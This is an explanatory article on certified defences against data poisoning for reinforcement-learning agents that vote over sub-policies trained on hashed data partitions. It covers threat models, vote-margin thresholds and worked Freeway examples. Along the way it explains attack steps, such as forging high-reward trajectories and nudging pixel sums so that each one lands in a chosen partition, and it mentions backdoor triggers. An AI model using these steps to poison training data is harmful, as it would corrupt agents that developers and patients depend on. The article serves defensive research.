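# Poisoning attacks on reinforcement-learning agents that decide by vote

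## Agents that decide by vote, and how their training can be poisoned

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from rewards which actions to choose. Most agents use a single learned decision rule, but some use dozens, each trained separately, and take the action that gets the most votes. Researchers first built voting agents because they performed better. They now also use voting to limit the effect of tampering with the training data. If the developer divides the data among the voters, someone who tampers with part of it controls only some of the votes. The number of votes needed to steer the agent depends on the counting rule and on how far the voters agree, and in many cases one can calculate it exactly.

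### The vocabulary, on one Atari game

The Farama Foundation's *Freeway* is a version of an old Atari game for testing learning programs. The player guides a chicken across lanes of traffic and earns a point each time it reaches the top of the screen. At each step, the player can move the chicken up, move it down or do nothing.

The *state* is the situation in which the agent has to act, here the picture on the screen, 210 by 160 pixels. After each *action* the game returns a *reward*, 1 if the chicken has just got across and 0 otherwise, and a new state. A *policy* is a rule that takes a state and gives an action; in most current agents it is a neural network. One play of the game, from the starting position to the end or to a fixed number of steps H, is an *episode*. The step-by-step record of it (state, action, reward, next state, and so on) is a *trajectory*. The *return*, or cumulative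 reward, is the sum of the rewards in an episode:

J = r_0 + r_1 + … + r_(H−1)

Training aims to maximize J. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022), the main theoretical work on voting agents under attack, limited Freeway episodes to 1,000 steps. In these episodes, a single policy trained in the ordinary way earned an average return of 12.00, so the chicken crossed the road about twelve times per episode.

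An agent's actions affect the states it sees later, whereas an image classifier's mistakes don't change which image comes next. In Freeway, a chicken that steps forward at the wrong moment is hit by a car, which changes the rest of the episode. An attacker therefore needs to corrupt only a few decisions if they are the right ones. Freeway offers few such opportunities because the agent moves forward at most steps and stops only for traffic. In Breakout, another Atari game, where a paddle has to return a ball, one move in the wrong direction as the ball comes down can lose the ball.

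### Learning from other people's recordings

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on previously collected data, with no further collection online (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020, *Offline Reinforcement Learning*). This is useful when learning by trial and error would be dangerous. An agent can safely learn the game Freeway by playing it, but a hospital cannot let a program find out by trial which doses harm patients. The paper names healthcare, education and robotics among the fields that stand to gain.

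In offline learning, the training data are a fixed set of logged trajectories, D. Wu and colleagues had 121,892 of them for Freeway. Because the trajectories include rewards, the algorithm can go beyond imitation by estimating which actions led to good returns and preferring those, even where the recorded player usually did something else. A forged trajectory can therefore mislead the algorithm either by showing bad actions or by attaching rewards to actions that earned none. In Freeway, for example, it could show the chicken scoring points for standing still at the kerb.

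Often someone other than the developer records the training data. The Farama Foundation's public *Freeway* dataset for offline training, for example, contains the play of an expert agent that other people built. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that anyone can provide data, so its attacker is a malicious provider or someone who processes the data before it reaches the developer. Such an attacker might corrupt the collection process and supply whole false trajectories, or might edit single transitions in a finished file. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats these as separate threats.

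Poisoning the training data works, at least on agents with one policy. *BAFFLE* (2022) planted backdoors in agents across four tasks by changing 10% of the data. The agents performed well until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appeared in their observations, and then their performance dropped sharply. Further training on clean data did not remove the backdoors. For policies that copy recorded demonstrations, *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (2025) reports a strong backdoor effect from poisoning about 2.3% of the training set. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (December 2025) still describes current offline algorithms as fragile. These percentages cannot be assumed to hold for a voting agent, whose developers split the data before training, but they are a fair reason to want one.

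### Poisoning, and attacks on a finished agent

*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) defines poisoning as an attack in which a malicious actor manipulates the training data, either to make the model worse in general or to induce a specific unwanted behaviour. The attacker usually finishes tampering before the agent begins to act.

Another large family of attacks alters only what a trained agent observes, for instance by adding faint noise to the Freeway screen so that the policy no longer responds to a car. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), a paper on agents that learn from human preferences, makes the same distinction in its survey of the field. It separates attacks that corrupt rewards, actions or the workings of the environment during learning from attacks that perturb observations at decision time. The distinction matters for defence because splitting the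 training data among voters limits the damage from poisoning but gives no guarantee against noise that fools all the voters equally.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker acts both during training, by poisoning the data, and afterwards, by showing the agent a trigger. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), a vote protects against these attacks too, provided that the trigger would fail on a model with clean training data. This condition is needed because the vote can guarantee only that the poisoned agent will act as the clean agent would have acted on the same state, trigger included. The guarantee doesn't help if the trigger, such as a sticker on the screen, would have fooled the clean agent.

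An attacker with access to the trained networks could also change their parameters directly. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) calls this model poisoning and describes data poisoning as the more realistic scenario. The method makes little difference to the vote count, because a policy the attacker controls has one vote on each state either way.

### From better play to defence

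Voting agents predate concerns about poisoning their training. Wiering and van Hasselt (2008), in *Ensemble Algorithms in Reinforcement Learning*, combined quite different learning algorithms in one agent. Each algorithm learned its own policy from the same experience, and majority voting was one way to choose an action. Their goal was faster learning and better final performance, not security.

In *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016), Osband, Blundell and colleagues gave a network for Atari games ten output branches, or heads, each of which made its own estimate of how good every action was. They used the heads mainly for exploration, with the agent following one head for a whole episode. For the best play, they had the agent take the action with the most votes, which often beat following any single head. They also treated the spread of the votes as a measure of uncertainty, much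 as defenders do today. *Unifying Ensemble Methods for Q-learning* (2019) lists stability, robustness to perturbation and exploration among the uses of such ensembles.

These designs do little to stop a poisoner. Osband and colleagues' ten heads shared one network, and in the Atari runs all ten learned from all the data, so a single bad trajectory could affect every voter. Bagging, a classical method that trains each model on its own random sample, is somewhat better, but the samples overlap, so the same bad item can appear in many of them. The simplest way to provably limit the damage is to split the data among the models without overlap.

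In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divided the training images for an image classification task into non-overlapping parts, trained one classifier on each part, and returned the class with the most votes. Adding or removing one training image changes only one part, so it changes at most one classifier and one vote. They could therefore use the votes on a given test image to compute a *certificate*, a proved guarantee that no attack up to a stated size would change the answer. Others had already tried bagging as a practical defense against poisoning, but Levine and Feizi believed theirs was the first certificate of this kind against arbitrary insertions and deletions.

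Their results also show that the guarantee depends heavily on the task. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they certified at least half against nine inserted images. Presumably the classifiers disagree more on photographs because a small part of the data is enough to learn to recognise digits but too little to learn to recognise objects such as frogs.

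Wu and colleagues adapted the method to reinforcement learning in 2022, replacing images with trajectories and classes with actions. The adaptation required more than these substitutions. An agent has to do well over a whole episode, so a guarantee for one decision is not enough. It also encounters states in sequence, so it can use votes from recent steps.

### Split, train, vote

The developer begins by choosing the number of parts, u, which in Wu and colleagues' experiments was 30, 50 or 100. A hash function h, a fixed recipe that turns a trajectory τ into a whole number, decides where each trajectory goes. Part i receives the trajectories whose number leaves the remainder i on division by u:

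D_i = {τ in D : h(τ) ≡ i (mod u)}, for i = 0, 1, …, u − 1

For the Atari games, the number was the sum of all pixel values in all frames of the trajectory. If that sum were 812,734,517 and u were 50, the trajectory would go to part 17.

The recipe looks arbitrary, and it can be, as long as the assignment depends on the trajectory itself and on nothing else. Suppose the developer instead cut the data file into fifty consecutive blocks of fixed length. One forged trajectory at the top of the file would push the last trajectory of each block into the next block. All fifty blocks would change, and the attacker would have reached every voter for the price of one insertion. With the hash, an added or removed trajectory changes exactly one part. (A replacement can change two: the part that loses the old trajectory and the part that gains the new one.)

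Next, the developer trains one *sub-policy*, π_i, independently on each part, using the same offline algorithm for all of them. This training must be reproducible. The guarantee compares the agent after an attack with the agent that would have existed without it, so a part the attack didn't change must yield the same sub-policy in both cases. Levine and Feizi made training reproducible for classifiers by sorting the data in each part before training and fixing the random seed.

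Splitting the training data gives each sub-policy less to learn from. If the hash spreads 121,892 Freeway trajectories evenly across 50 parts, each sub-policy gets about 2,400. Splitting reduced performance modestly on this game. With a new vote at each state, 50 sub-policies earned 10.95 on average, compared with 12.00 for the single policy trained on all the data.

To act in state s, the agent runs all u sub-policies on it and counts the votes for each action a:

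n_a(s) = the number of sub-policies i for which π_i(s) = a

The agent takes the action with the most votes. The sub-policies and the counting rule together make up the whole agent, called the *aggregated policy*. Suppose the lane ahead is nearly clear and, of 50 sub-policies, 31 choose up, 14 choose to do nothing and 5 choose down. The chicken moves up. The *vote margin*, the leading action's votes minus the runner-up's, is 17.

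Wu and colleagues settle ties by ranking the actions in a fixed order, for instance by number, and choosing the tied action that ranks first. In Freeway, the actions are numbered 0 (do nothing), 1 (up) and 2 (down), so 25 votes for doing nothing and 25 for up would leave the chicken where it is. If a coin toss settled ties, even an untouched agent could act differently on two runs, and nobody could prove that an attack leaves its action the same. The fixed order slightly favours some actions, and in a close vote that can decide whether the attacker needs one more sub-policy.

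The *per-state vote*, which Wu and colleagues abbreviate as PARL, counts votes on the current state alone. Their *fixed-window vote* (TPARL) adds up the votes on the last W states, on the assumption that a good action at one moment is usually still good at the next. At each step, their *variable-window vote* (DPARL) uses the window length, up to a set maximum, that gives the largest average vote margin.

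Under all three rules, a forged trajectory reaches only one sub-policy, whatever it contains. Its effect on that sub-policy is hard to predict, so the analysis assumes the worst case, in which the attacker controls the sub-policy's vote in every state. Such a sub-policy is called *corrupted*. An attacker who adds or removes K trajectories corrupts at most K sub-policies, so at least u − K still vote in every state as they would have without the attack. The analysis can therefore ignore how the forgery works and count votes to determine which actions the attacker can produce with K corrupted sub-policies.

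## State what the attacker can change, knows and wants

A threat model is a written statement of what the attacker can change, what the attacker knows and what the attacker wants. Every certificate for a voting agent depends on one. For a Freeway agent with 50 sub-policies it might read:

The attacker can add, remove or replace training trajectories, up to a poisoning size of 16, and can write anything in them. The attacker knows the hash function, the training algorithm and the rest of the data, but cannot alter the training code or the game the finished agent plays. The attacker wants to make the chicken wait when the unpoisoned agent would have moved it up.

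### The budget

Wu and colleagues measure the size of an attack by comparing the clean dataset D with the poisoned dataset D̃. The *symmetric difference* of the two contains every trajectory that is in one of them but not in the other:

D ⊖ D̃ = (D \ D̃) ∪ (D̃ \ D)

Here D \ D̃ is the set of trajectories the attacker removed, and D̃ \ D is the set the attacker added. The *poisoning size*, K, is the number of trajectories in D ⊖ D̃, which combines the two sets. Inserting or removing a trajectory adds 1 to K. Replacing one adds 2, because it removes the old trajectory and inserts a new one. Any edit to a trajectory, however small, counts as a replacement, so brightening one pixel in one frame adds as much to K as rewriting the whole trajectory.

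Suppose the tolerable poisoning threshold at some step is 16, meaning that no attack with K up to 16 can change the agent's action there. That covers 16 insertions, 16 removals or a mixture such as 5 replacements and 6 insertions, but only 8 replacements on their own. Reading the threshold as "16 poisoned trajectories" overestimates the protection by a factor of two if the attacker edits existing trajectories.

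A budget counted in whole trajectories is a poor fit for edits to single transitions. For example, an attacker who alters one frame in each of 20 trajectories has a poisoning size of 40.

The factor of two is too pessimistic for some attackers. Replacing a trajectory affects two sub-policies only if the old and new trajectories belong to different parts. Levine and Feizi used this to defend against attackers who can change only the labels of training images. They assigned each image to a part without using its label, so a relabelled image stayed in its part and affected only one classifier. The Atari hash has a similar property, although Wu and colleagues don't mention it. The hash adds up pixel values and ignores the recorded actions and rewards. If the attacker can edit only rewards, every edited trajectory stays in its part, and a threshold of 16 covers 16 edited trajectories instead of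 8.

The definition also doesn't count exact duplicates. D is a set, so a copy of a trajectory already in it adds nothing to the symmetric difference, but a training program that keeps the copies would give that trajectory more weight. The developer should either delete exact duplicates or count each copy as an insertion.

In practice the developer has one dataset and can't tell whether it is clean. This does not matter for the threshold, because the symmetric difference between two datasets is the same in both directions. The developer can compute the threshold from the agent trained on the available data. If the threshold is at least K and the clean data lie within K of the available data, an agent trained on the clean data would have taken the same action.

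### From trajectories to sub-policies

The budget is measured in trajectories, but the votes depend on the sub-policies. To relate the two, we write D_i and D̃_i for part i of the clean and poisoned data, and π_i and π̃_i for the sub-policies trained on them.

1. Suppose D_i and D̃_i differ. Then some trajectory is in one and not in the other. The hash sends a given trajectory to the same part in both datasets, so this trajectory can't have moved in from elsewhere. It must be in D ⊖ D̃.
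2. Each trajectory in D ⊖ D̃ belongs to exactly one part, so at most K parts differ.
3. If D_i and D̃_i are the same, then the same training procedure produces the same sub-policy, and π̃_i(s) = π_i(s) in every state s.

It follows that

|{i : π̃_i ≠ π_i}| ≤ K

Changing K trajectories corrupts at most K sub-policies. Levine and Feizi proved this for image classifiers, and the same argument applies to trajectories. The number is lower when several changed trajectories hash to the same part. For example, five forged trajectories that hash to parts 4, 17, 17, 17 and 30 corrupt three sub-policies, and a thousand that all hash to part 17 give the attacker control of only one vote.

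Steps 1 and 2 need a fixed assignment that depends only on the trajectory's content. Step 3 needs independent, reproducible training on each part. The hash can otherwise be chosen freely, though Levine and Feizi recommend one whose outputs are much larger than the number of parts, so that the parts are roughly equal in size. Pixel sums are suitable for Atari. Wu and colleagues also tested a driving simulator, whose states are decimal positions and velocities. For these states, they split each number's 32-bit representation into two 16-bit integers and summed all the integers.

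Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) generalized the argument in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, which studies neural networks that classify the nodes of a graph, where the data points depend on one another. They distinguish objects known to be clean from suspect objects, which the attacker might have changed. When the data is split into parts, the choice of part for a suspect object may depend only on that object and the clean ones. The developer may copy the clean objects into every part.

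If one change can reach d parts, K changes can corrupt up to dK sub-policies. A vote that can withstand 16 corrupted sub-policies has a tolerable poisoning threshold of 16 changes when d is 1, 8 when d is 2 and 5 when d is 3.

### Why assume such a powerful attacker?

The proof holds even if the attacker knows the hash function and targets particular sub-policies. This is realistic for the published systems, because Wu and colleagues put their reference code online. Targeting is also easy when the hash is a pixel sum. With 50 parts, making one pixel brighter by 6 moves a trajectory from part 17 to part 23. A less transparent hash, such as the MD5 function that Gosch and colleagues used, would only slow the attacker down, since about 50 small variations of a forged trajectory should be enough to land one in the desired part.

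A developer could keep the hash secret, but the benefit is smaller than one might expect. If 16 forged trajectories fall at random into 50 parts, they reach on average

50 × (1 − 0.98^16) ≈ 13.8

different sub-policies, against 16 with perfect aim. Levine and Feizi made a similar comparison for 200 changed labels in a dataset of 60,000, with 50 labels for each classifier. In the worst case the changes reach 16.7% of the classifiers, and with random selection they reach an expected 15.4%. Secrecy has one other advantage, which is that the attacker can't single out the sub-policies whose votes are most worth changing. This helps when the vote is split and hardly at all when it is nearly unanimous. A guarantee that relied on secrecy would in any case fail as soon as somebody leaked the function.

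The other strong assumption is that one forged trajectory gives the attacker complete control of a sub-policy. This is true for some learning algorithms. In their proofs, Wu and colleagues consider an algorithm that looks up the most similar state in its training data and repeats the action with the highest recorded reward. The attacker inserts a trajectory containing the target state, the desired action and an infinite reward, and adjusts some other detail until the hash assigns the trajectory to the chosen sub-policy. The sub-policy then takes the desired action in that state.

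The algorithms in the experiments are much harder to manipulate. DQN, for example, trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action. One forgery among the thousands of Freeway trajectories in a part would presumably have a modest effect, although nobody has a general theory of how large. The assumption of full control makes the guarantee valid for any training algorithm, but it exaggerates what most attackers could do. The proof therefore doesn't rule out an attack that exceeds the threshold, but such an attack may still fail.

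### What breaks the step

Most of the ways to lose the guarantee are ordinary engineering conveniences. The most tempting is probably a shared encoder, a network that turns each frame into a short list of useful features. Each sub-policy gets only a fiftieth of the data, whereas a shared encoder can be trained on all of it. However, a single forged trajectory (a poisoning size of 1) then influences the encoder and may corrupt all 50 sub-policies.

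Levine and Feizi's results show how much accuracy a developer can lose by not sharing learned features between voters. Their defence against label changes used features learned from all the images, which was safe because the attacker could not change the images. On CIFAR-10 with 50 parts, it classified 90.89% of test images correctly, compared with 70.16% without sharing. Similarly, the voters in an agent can safely share an encoder if the developer trained it only on recordings the attacker could not alter. If the encoder comes from a third party, the threat model must also include that party's training data.

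Normalisation is easier to overlook. Programs often rescale their inputs using an average and a spread, and Levine and Feizi found that the code they built on computed these constants from the whole training set, even when it trained on a small subset. They called the error minor and computed separate constants for each part. With rewards, the damage could be much greater. If a developer divides all rewards by the largest return in the dataset, one trajectory with a forged return of a million would shrink every genuine reward almost to zero for every sub-policy.

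The papers do not discuss settings tuned on pooled data, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose the developer tries several learning rates, checks each against a sample of all the trajectories, and trains every sub-policy with the best one. A few forged trajectories in the sample could change which rate is chosen, and so change every sub-policy. Tuning the window length W in a fixed-window vote this way carries the same risk, since W affects how the agent counts every vote. Wu and colleagues used settings from a public code base and trained each Atari sub-policy for a fixed 50 epochs. Developers can avoid the problem by fixing the settings in advance or by tuning each sub-policy only on its own part of the data.

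Step 1 of the proof fails if a trajectory's assignment depends on other trajectories, as it does when the file is cut into consecutive blocks or when the data are sorted and dealt out in turn. Levine and Feizi used sorting in their defence against label changes because it makes the parts more equal. On MNIST with 3,000 parts, it raised the number of label changes that at least half the test images could withstand from 606 to 645. They could rely on the sorted order only because they assumed the attacker could not change the images. An attacker who can write trajectories can change their order.

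Filters applied before the split can have a milder version of this fault. If a developer keeps only the 10% of trajectories with the highest returns, a forged trajectory with a high return gets in and may push out a genuine one, which probably belonged to a different part. In that case, one insertion affects two sub-policies. This is the case d = 2 in Gosch and colleagues' formula, and it halves the threshold rather than eliminating it.

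Neural-network training uses random numbers, for instance to set the initial parameters, and a random seed determines those numbers. Levine and Feizi fixed a different seed for each part so that the classifiers did not all start out alike. Wu and colleagues do not mention seeds. If the seeds vary from run to run, an untouched part can produce a different sub-policy each time, and step 3 fails as written.

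I do not think this invalidates the proof, though my argument goes slightly beyond the papers. As long as the seeds do not depend on the data, the proof still holds if we compare the poisoned agent with the clean agent that the same seeds would have produced.

A seed computed from the whole data file would not qualify. Another option is to accept randomness and a weaker conclusion. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, bagging permits random training procedures, but its bounds are then probabilistic.

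The proof fails if an attacker alters the training code. The same program trains every sub-policy, so one altered line can corrupt all of them without changing any trajectory. Wu and colleagues warn users not to rely on the guarantee if an attacker can modify the training algorithm. The programs that compute the hash and count the votes also need protection from tampering.

### Three goals

The attacker's least demanding goal is an *untargeted attack*, which succeeds if the agent takes any action other than the one the clean agent would have taken. Wu and colleagues give the example of a car that should brake when it detects pedestrians, where almost any other action would be disastrous. The relevant figure for the defender is the tolerable poisoning threshold at that step.

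In a *targeted attack*, the attacker wants the agent to take one particular action. For example, an attacker might profit when a hospital's program prescribes a certain drug. This takes at least as many corrupted sub-policies as changing the action to any other, and often more. In the Freeway vote of 31 for up, 14 for waiting and 5 for down, an attacker who wants the chicken to go down must corrupt more sub-policies than one who only wants it not to go up. To assess a targeted attack, the defender needs the *possible action set*, which contains every action an attacker with budget K could bring about.

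An attacker may instead want to lower the return, no matter which actions change. The defender then needs a lower bound on the return over the whole episode. A changed action doesn't always reduce the return, since a chicken that waits for one step on an empty road may still get across in time. So an agent can have low thresholds at many steps and still perform acceptably under attack. If the game is deterministic and the threshold is at least K at every step of an episode, an attacker with budget K can't change anything in that episode, including the return.

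Some attackers want to teach the agent an entire policy of their own, a goal that Wu and colleagues found in earlier work on falsified rewards. This is much harder than forcing one action, because the same corrupted sub-policies have to work in every state. Calculations for single steps leave out this difficulty. Levine and Feizi point out that their certificates allow the attacker to use the full poisoning budget separately against each test image, and thresholds for individual game states allow the same. A real attacker has to choose one set of forgeries before the agent plays.

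### Two points of entry

When the attacker acts through the data, the developer has to estimate K, which depends on who supplies the trajectories. If one malicious contributor recorded 2,000 of them, K may be 2,000, far more than 50 sub-policies can withstand. The general form of the proof suggests a remedy, though the paper does not propose it for this purpose. The developer can treat each contributor's whole collection as one object and assign it to a part by the contributor's identity. A malicious contributor then corrupts only one sub-policy, however many trajectories they supplied. The developer must be able to verify identities, or one person could register fifty times. The parts may also be very unequal in size.

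The attacker may also supply finished sub-policies. A developer might download some of them, or several hospitals might each train one on their own records and send only the result. Wu and colleagues consider only poisoned data, so the following extends their argument. The developer assumes a limit c on the number of corrupted sub-policies directly, rather than deriving it from the number of poisoned trajectories, and counts votes as before. For example, the developer might assume that at most 3 of the 50 sub-policies come from dishonest suppliers. If the attacker can also poison the data used to train the other sub-policies, at most c + K sub-policies are corrupted in total.

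The supplier of a policy does have full control over it, since the supplier can choose its vote in every state. The supplier can make the policy behave perfectly in every test and badly on one rare screen, so good test results are weak evidence that c is small. The developer should also count sub-policies rather than suppliers, since a company that provides four sub-policies has four votes.

The assumption about c fails if the suppliers are less independent than they look. If ten honest hospitals all start from the same public model, their policies inherit its flaws, just as sub-policies with a common encoder share that encoder's flaws. Federated training has the same weakness because participants repeatedly average their models' parameters, so each participant's contribution reaches every model. Before choosing c, the developer needs to know where each policy's starting parameters came from,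 as well as who sent the policy.

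## Compute what it takes to change or force a vote on one state

Under the per-state vote, an attacker who controls K sub-policies can change K of the u votes on a state. Whether that is enough to alter the result is a counting problem that voting theorists had already studied as bribery. *How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate A Voting System?* (2012) distinguishes constructive bribery, which makes a chosen candidate win, from destructive bribery, which stops a chosen candidate from winning. A targeted attack on an agent is constructive, and an untargeted attack is destructive.

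Forcing the agent to take a particular action can require corrupting many more sub-policies than just changing its action. In an example from Wu and colleagues, 20 sub-policies vote on a state, with 10 choosing action 1, 9 choosing action 2 and 1 choosing action 3. Suppose ties go to the lower-numbered action. The agent takes action 1, and an attacker can change that to action 2 by corrupting one sub-policy but must corrupt seven to force action 3.

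### Changing the action

Call the agent's action a, and consider one rival, b. Write n_a and n_b for their votes without an attack, and ñ_a and ñ_b for their votes under one. The agent still prefers a to b if

ñ_a ≥ ñ_b + 1[b < a]

The last term is 1 if b ranks before a in the fixed order that settles ties, and 0 if it ranks after. So a must stay at least one vote ahead of a rival that wins ties, but can afford to draw level with a rival that loses them. Subtracting the right-hand side from the left, with the votes as they stand before the attack, gives a corrected margin:

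δ_b = n_a − n_b − 1[b < a]

The attacker has to push this below 0.

One corrupted sub-policy can lower the margin of *a* over *b* by two votes. *Run-Off Election* (2023), a paper on votes among classifiers, works through the cases. If a sub-policy switches its vote from *a* to *b*, then *a* loses a vote and *b* gains one, so the margin falls by two. The margin falls by one if a sub-policy switches from *a* to some third action, or from a third action to *b*. Corrupting a sub-policy that already votes for *b* does not lower the margin.

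K corrupted sub-policies therefore lower the margin by at most 2K, and a stays ahead of b as long as 2K ≤ δ_b. The strongest rival is the one with the smallest corrected margin, so the tolerable poisoning threshold is

K̄ = ⌊ (n_a − max (n_b + 1[b < a])) / 2 ⌋

where the maximum runs over all rivals b and the brackets mean rounding down. Levine and Feizi proved this formula for image classes, and it is Theorem 8 in the paper by Wu and colleagues.

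In the example, action 1 leads and also wins ties, so there is no correction. The margin over action 2 is 10 − 9 = 1, and half of that is 0.5, which rounds down to a threshold of 0. If one supporter of action 1 switches to action 2, the vote becomes 9, 10 and 1, and action 2 wins.

The tie-break affects the threshold only when the margin is even. With 11 votes for action 1 and 9 for action 2, the threshold is 1, because one switched vote produces a 10 to 10 tie, which action 1 wins. If action 2 leads 11 to 9 instead, the threshold is 0, because action 2 loses the tie. Wu and colleagues also state the rule informally, requiring a margin larger than 2K. This is slightly too strict, since a margin of exactly 2K is enough when the leader wins ties.

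An attacker can change a vote by corrupting fewer sub-policies than the margin, because each one that switches from the winning action to the runner-up narrows the margin by two. In the Freeway vote of 31 for up, 14 for waiting and 5 for down, the margin is 17. Waiting is action 0 and wins ties against up, so the formula counts 15 votes for it. The vote therefore withstands (31 − 15)/2 = 8 corrupted sub-policies, and nine are enough to stop the chicken.

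The formula can compare the leader, a, with one rival at a time, even when there are many rivals. Suppose the attacker pushes b past a, but a third action, c, ends up ahead of both. The agent's action has still changed, and the attacker could have aimed for c with no more poisoning. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) prove in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* that this reasoning holds even if some voters are harder to corrupt than others. It applies only to an attacker who doesn't mind which action replaces a.

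### Forcing a particular action

Now let a be the action the attacker wants.

1. Each corrupted sub-policy can add at most one vote for a, so a ends with at most n_a + K votes.
2. For a to win, every rival b must end with no more than n_a + K votes, or one fewer if b wins ties against a.
3. Rival b must therefore lose at least n_b − n_a − K + 1[b < a] votes. If this number is negative, b need not lose any.
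4. Each corrupted sub-policy takes a vote from at most one rival. The losses in step 3, added up over all the rivals, can't exceed K.

Action a is thus within reach of an attacker with budget K only if

Σ max{n_b − n_a − K + 1[b < a], 0} ≤ K

with the sum running over all rivals. This is Theorem 4 in the paper by Wu and colleagues, and the actions that satisfy it make up the possible action set for the per-state vote. K appears twice because each switched vote does two jobs: it raises the target and lowers a rival.

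For action 3 in the example, which starts with one vote and loses ties to both rivals, the sums are as follows.

| Corrupted sub-policies (K) | Most votes action 3 can have | Votes action 1 must lose | Votes action 2 must lose | Total to remove | Can the attacker force action 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 9 | No, 9 > 5 |
| 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 | No, 7 > 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 5 | Yes, 5 ≤ 7 |

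With seven changes, the attacker has two to spare and can take those votes from either rival. Taking four votes from action 1 and three from action 2 leaves final counts of 6, 6 and 8. With six changes, the attacker falls just short, because action 3 would have 7 votes and the other two actions would share the remaining 13, but neither may keep more than 6.

The possible action set in this state is therefore {1} when K is 0, {1, 2} when K is between 1 and 6, and {1, 2, 3} when K is 7 or more. As K grows, the total to remove shrinks (or stays at zero) while the budget rises, so an action that enters the set stays in it. A developer can find the smallest K needed to force a given action by trying K = 0, 1, 2, ... until the inequality holds.

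Election theory offers an independent check. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2006), in *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?*, give a method for making a candidate win with as few bribes as possible: take one vote from whoever is currently winning, give it to the candidate, and repeat until the candidate wins. Applied to the example, it runs

10-9-1 → 9-9-2 → 8-9-3 → 8-8-4 → 7-8-5 → 7-7-6 → 6-7-7 → 6-6-8

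which is seven steps. After the sixth, actions 2 and 3 are level and the tie goes to action 2. Faliszewski and colleagues normally count a shared first place as a win, and by that standard six bribes would be enough. The seventh is the price of losing ties.

Comparing action 3 only with the leader, action 1, can underestimate how many votes the attacker must switch. Action 1 is 9 votes ahead and wins ties. Each vote switched from action 1 to action 3 closes the gap by two, so five switches put action 3 ahead of action 1. But the counts for actions 1, 2 and 3 are then 5, 9 and 6, so action 2, whose votes did not change, wins. Wu and colleagues use the case of K = 5 to show that this shortcut gives a larger set of actions than the attacker can produce.

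The shortcut never omits a possible action, so a guarantee based on it is still valid. But it can include impossible actions, which makes the guarantee weaker than necessary. This matters for a bound on the return, where each extra action in the set means another line of play to examine.

The shortcut gives the right answer when the runner-up is weak. In the Freeway vote, forcing the chicken to go down takes 14 corrupted sub-policies by either method. Switching 14 votes from up to down leaves 17 for up, 14 for waiting and 19 for down, so waiting has too few votes to win. Forcing the chicken to wait takes only nine, the same as stopping it from going up, because waiting is the alternative that takes the fewest corrupted sub-policies. If an agent has only two actions, changing the action and forcing the other one are always the same.

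These numbers are all counts of sub-policies. An attacker who poisons the training data needs seven insertions to corrupt seven sub-policies, or possibly only four replacements.

### What "tight" means

Wu and colleagues describe both results as theoretically tight. For the threshold, this means that for any set of votes, there is a learning algorithm and a poisoned dataset of poisoning size K̄ + 1 for which the agent's action changes. They prove this by constructing the algorithm and the dataset.

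The algorithm is the memorising learner from the discussion of the threat model, which learns the action in any forged trajectory that pairs the state with a large enough reward. In the example, K̄ + 1 is 1, so the attacker needs one such trajectory. It must contain action 2 and target any one of the ten sub-policies that vote for action 1. The vote is then 9, 10 and 1.

The same construction can force a particular action. To force action 3, the attacker writes seven such trajectories containing action 3 and sends four to parts whose sub-policies vote for action 1 and three to parts whose sub-policies vote for action 2. Wu and colleagues prove that for every action in the possible action set, a poisoned dataset of this kind within the budget makes the agent choose that action. Each action needs its own dataset, so the attacker has to choose one action.

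Nobody can therefore improve the two formulas using the votes alone. A formula that gave a higher threshold for 10, 9 and 1, or left action 3 out of the set at K = 7, would be false for the memorising learner. A developer who uses a different learner may be able to prove more from facts about how that learner responds to its data.

Suppose a developer could prove that changing the vote of any supporter of action 1 takes at least three forged trajectories in that supporter's part of the data. To succeed against the 10, 9 and 1 vote, an attack must change at least one of those supporters' votes, because moving action 3's only supporter to action 2 just produces a tie, which action 1 wins. The threshold would therefore rise from 0 to 2 without any change in the votes.

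Mohgaonkar and colleagues study image classifiers whose attacker can falsify labels. They calculate how many false labels it takes to move each classifier to each class, then find the smallest combination that changes the result of the vote. With only ten classifiers, a count of votes can never certify more than five false labels, yet they certified a median of 219 on CIFAR-10 for one heavily regularised type of classifier. Their method relies on a mathematical description of extremely wide neural networks, so it may not carry over to the networks that play Atari games. Their result does show that a bound can be tight in general and still be far below the number of false labels a particular learner can withstand.

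Once some voters take more effort to change than others, taking votes from the current winner one by one may no longer be the attack that needs the least effort. Faliszewski and colleagues show that the least-effort attack is still easy to compute if voters differ only in the effort needed to change them, or only in the weight of their votes. If they differ in both, the problem is NP-complete even with two candidates, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. This is less of an obstacle than it sounds for a developer with 50 sub-policies, because the problem is easy when either the effort levels or the weights are small whole numbers.

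### Reading a low threshold

Wu and colleagues call a state with a low threshold a bottleneck state. The sub-policies disagree there, so a small attack can change the action. Their example, from the video game Pong, is much like the falling ball in Breakout, because one bad move as the ball reaches the paddle can lose the point. But a state can also have a low threshold when the choice of action matters little.

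Disagreement between the two leading actions helps an untargeted attack more than a targeted one. If 19 of the 20 sub-policies voted for action 1 and one for action 3, an attacker would need to change ten votes, whether to change the action or to force action 3. If actions 1, 2 and 3 instead had 10, 9 and 1 votes, changing one vote would be enough to change the action, but forcing action 3 would still take seven. Action 3 starts with one vote and needs at least eight to win, even when the remaining votes are split evenly between the other two actions.

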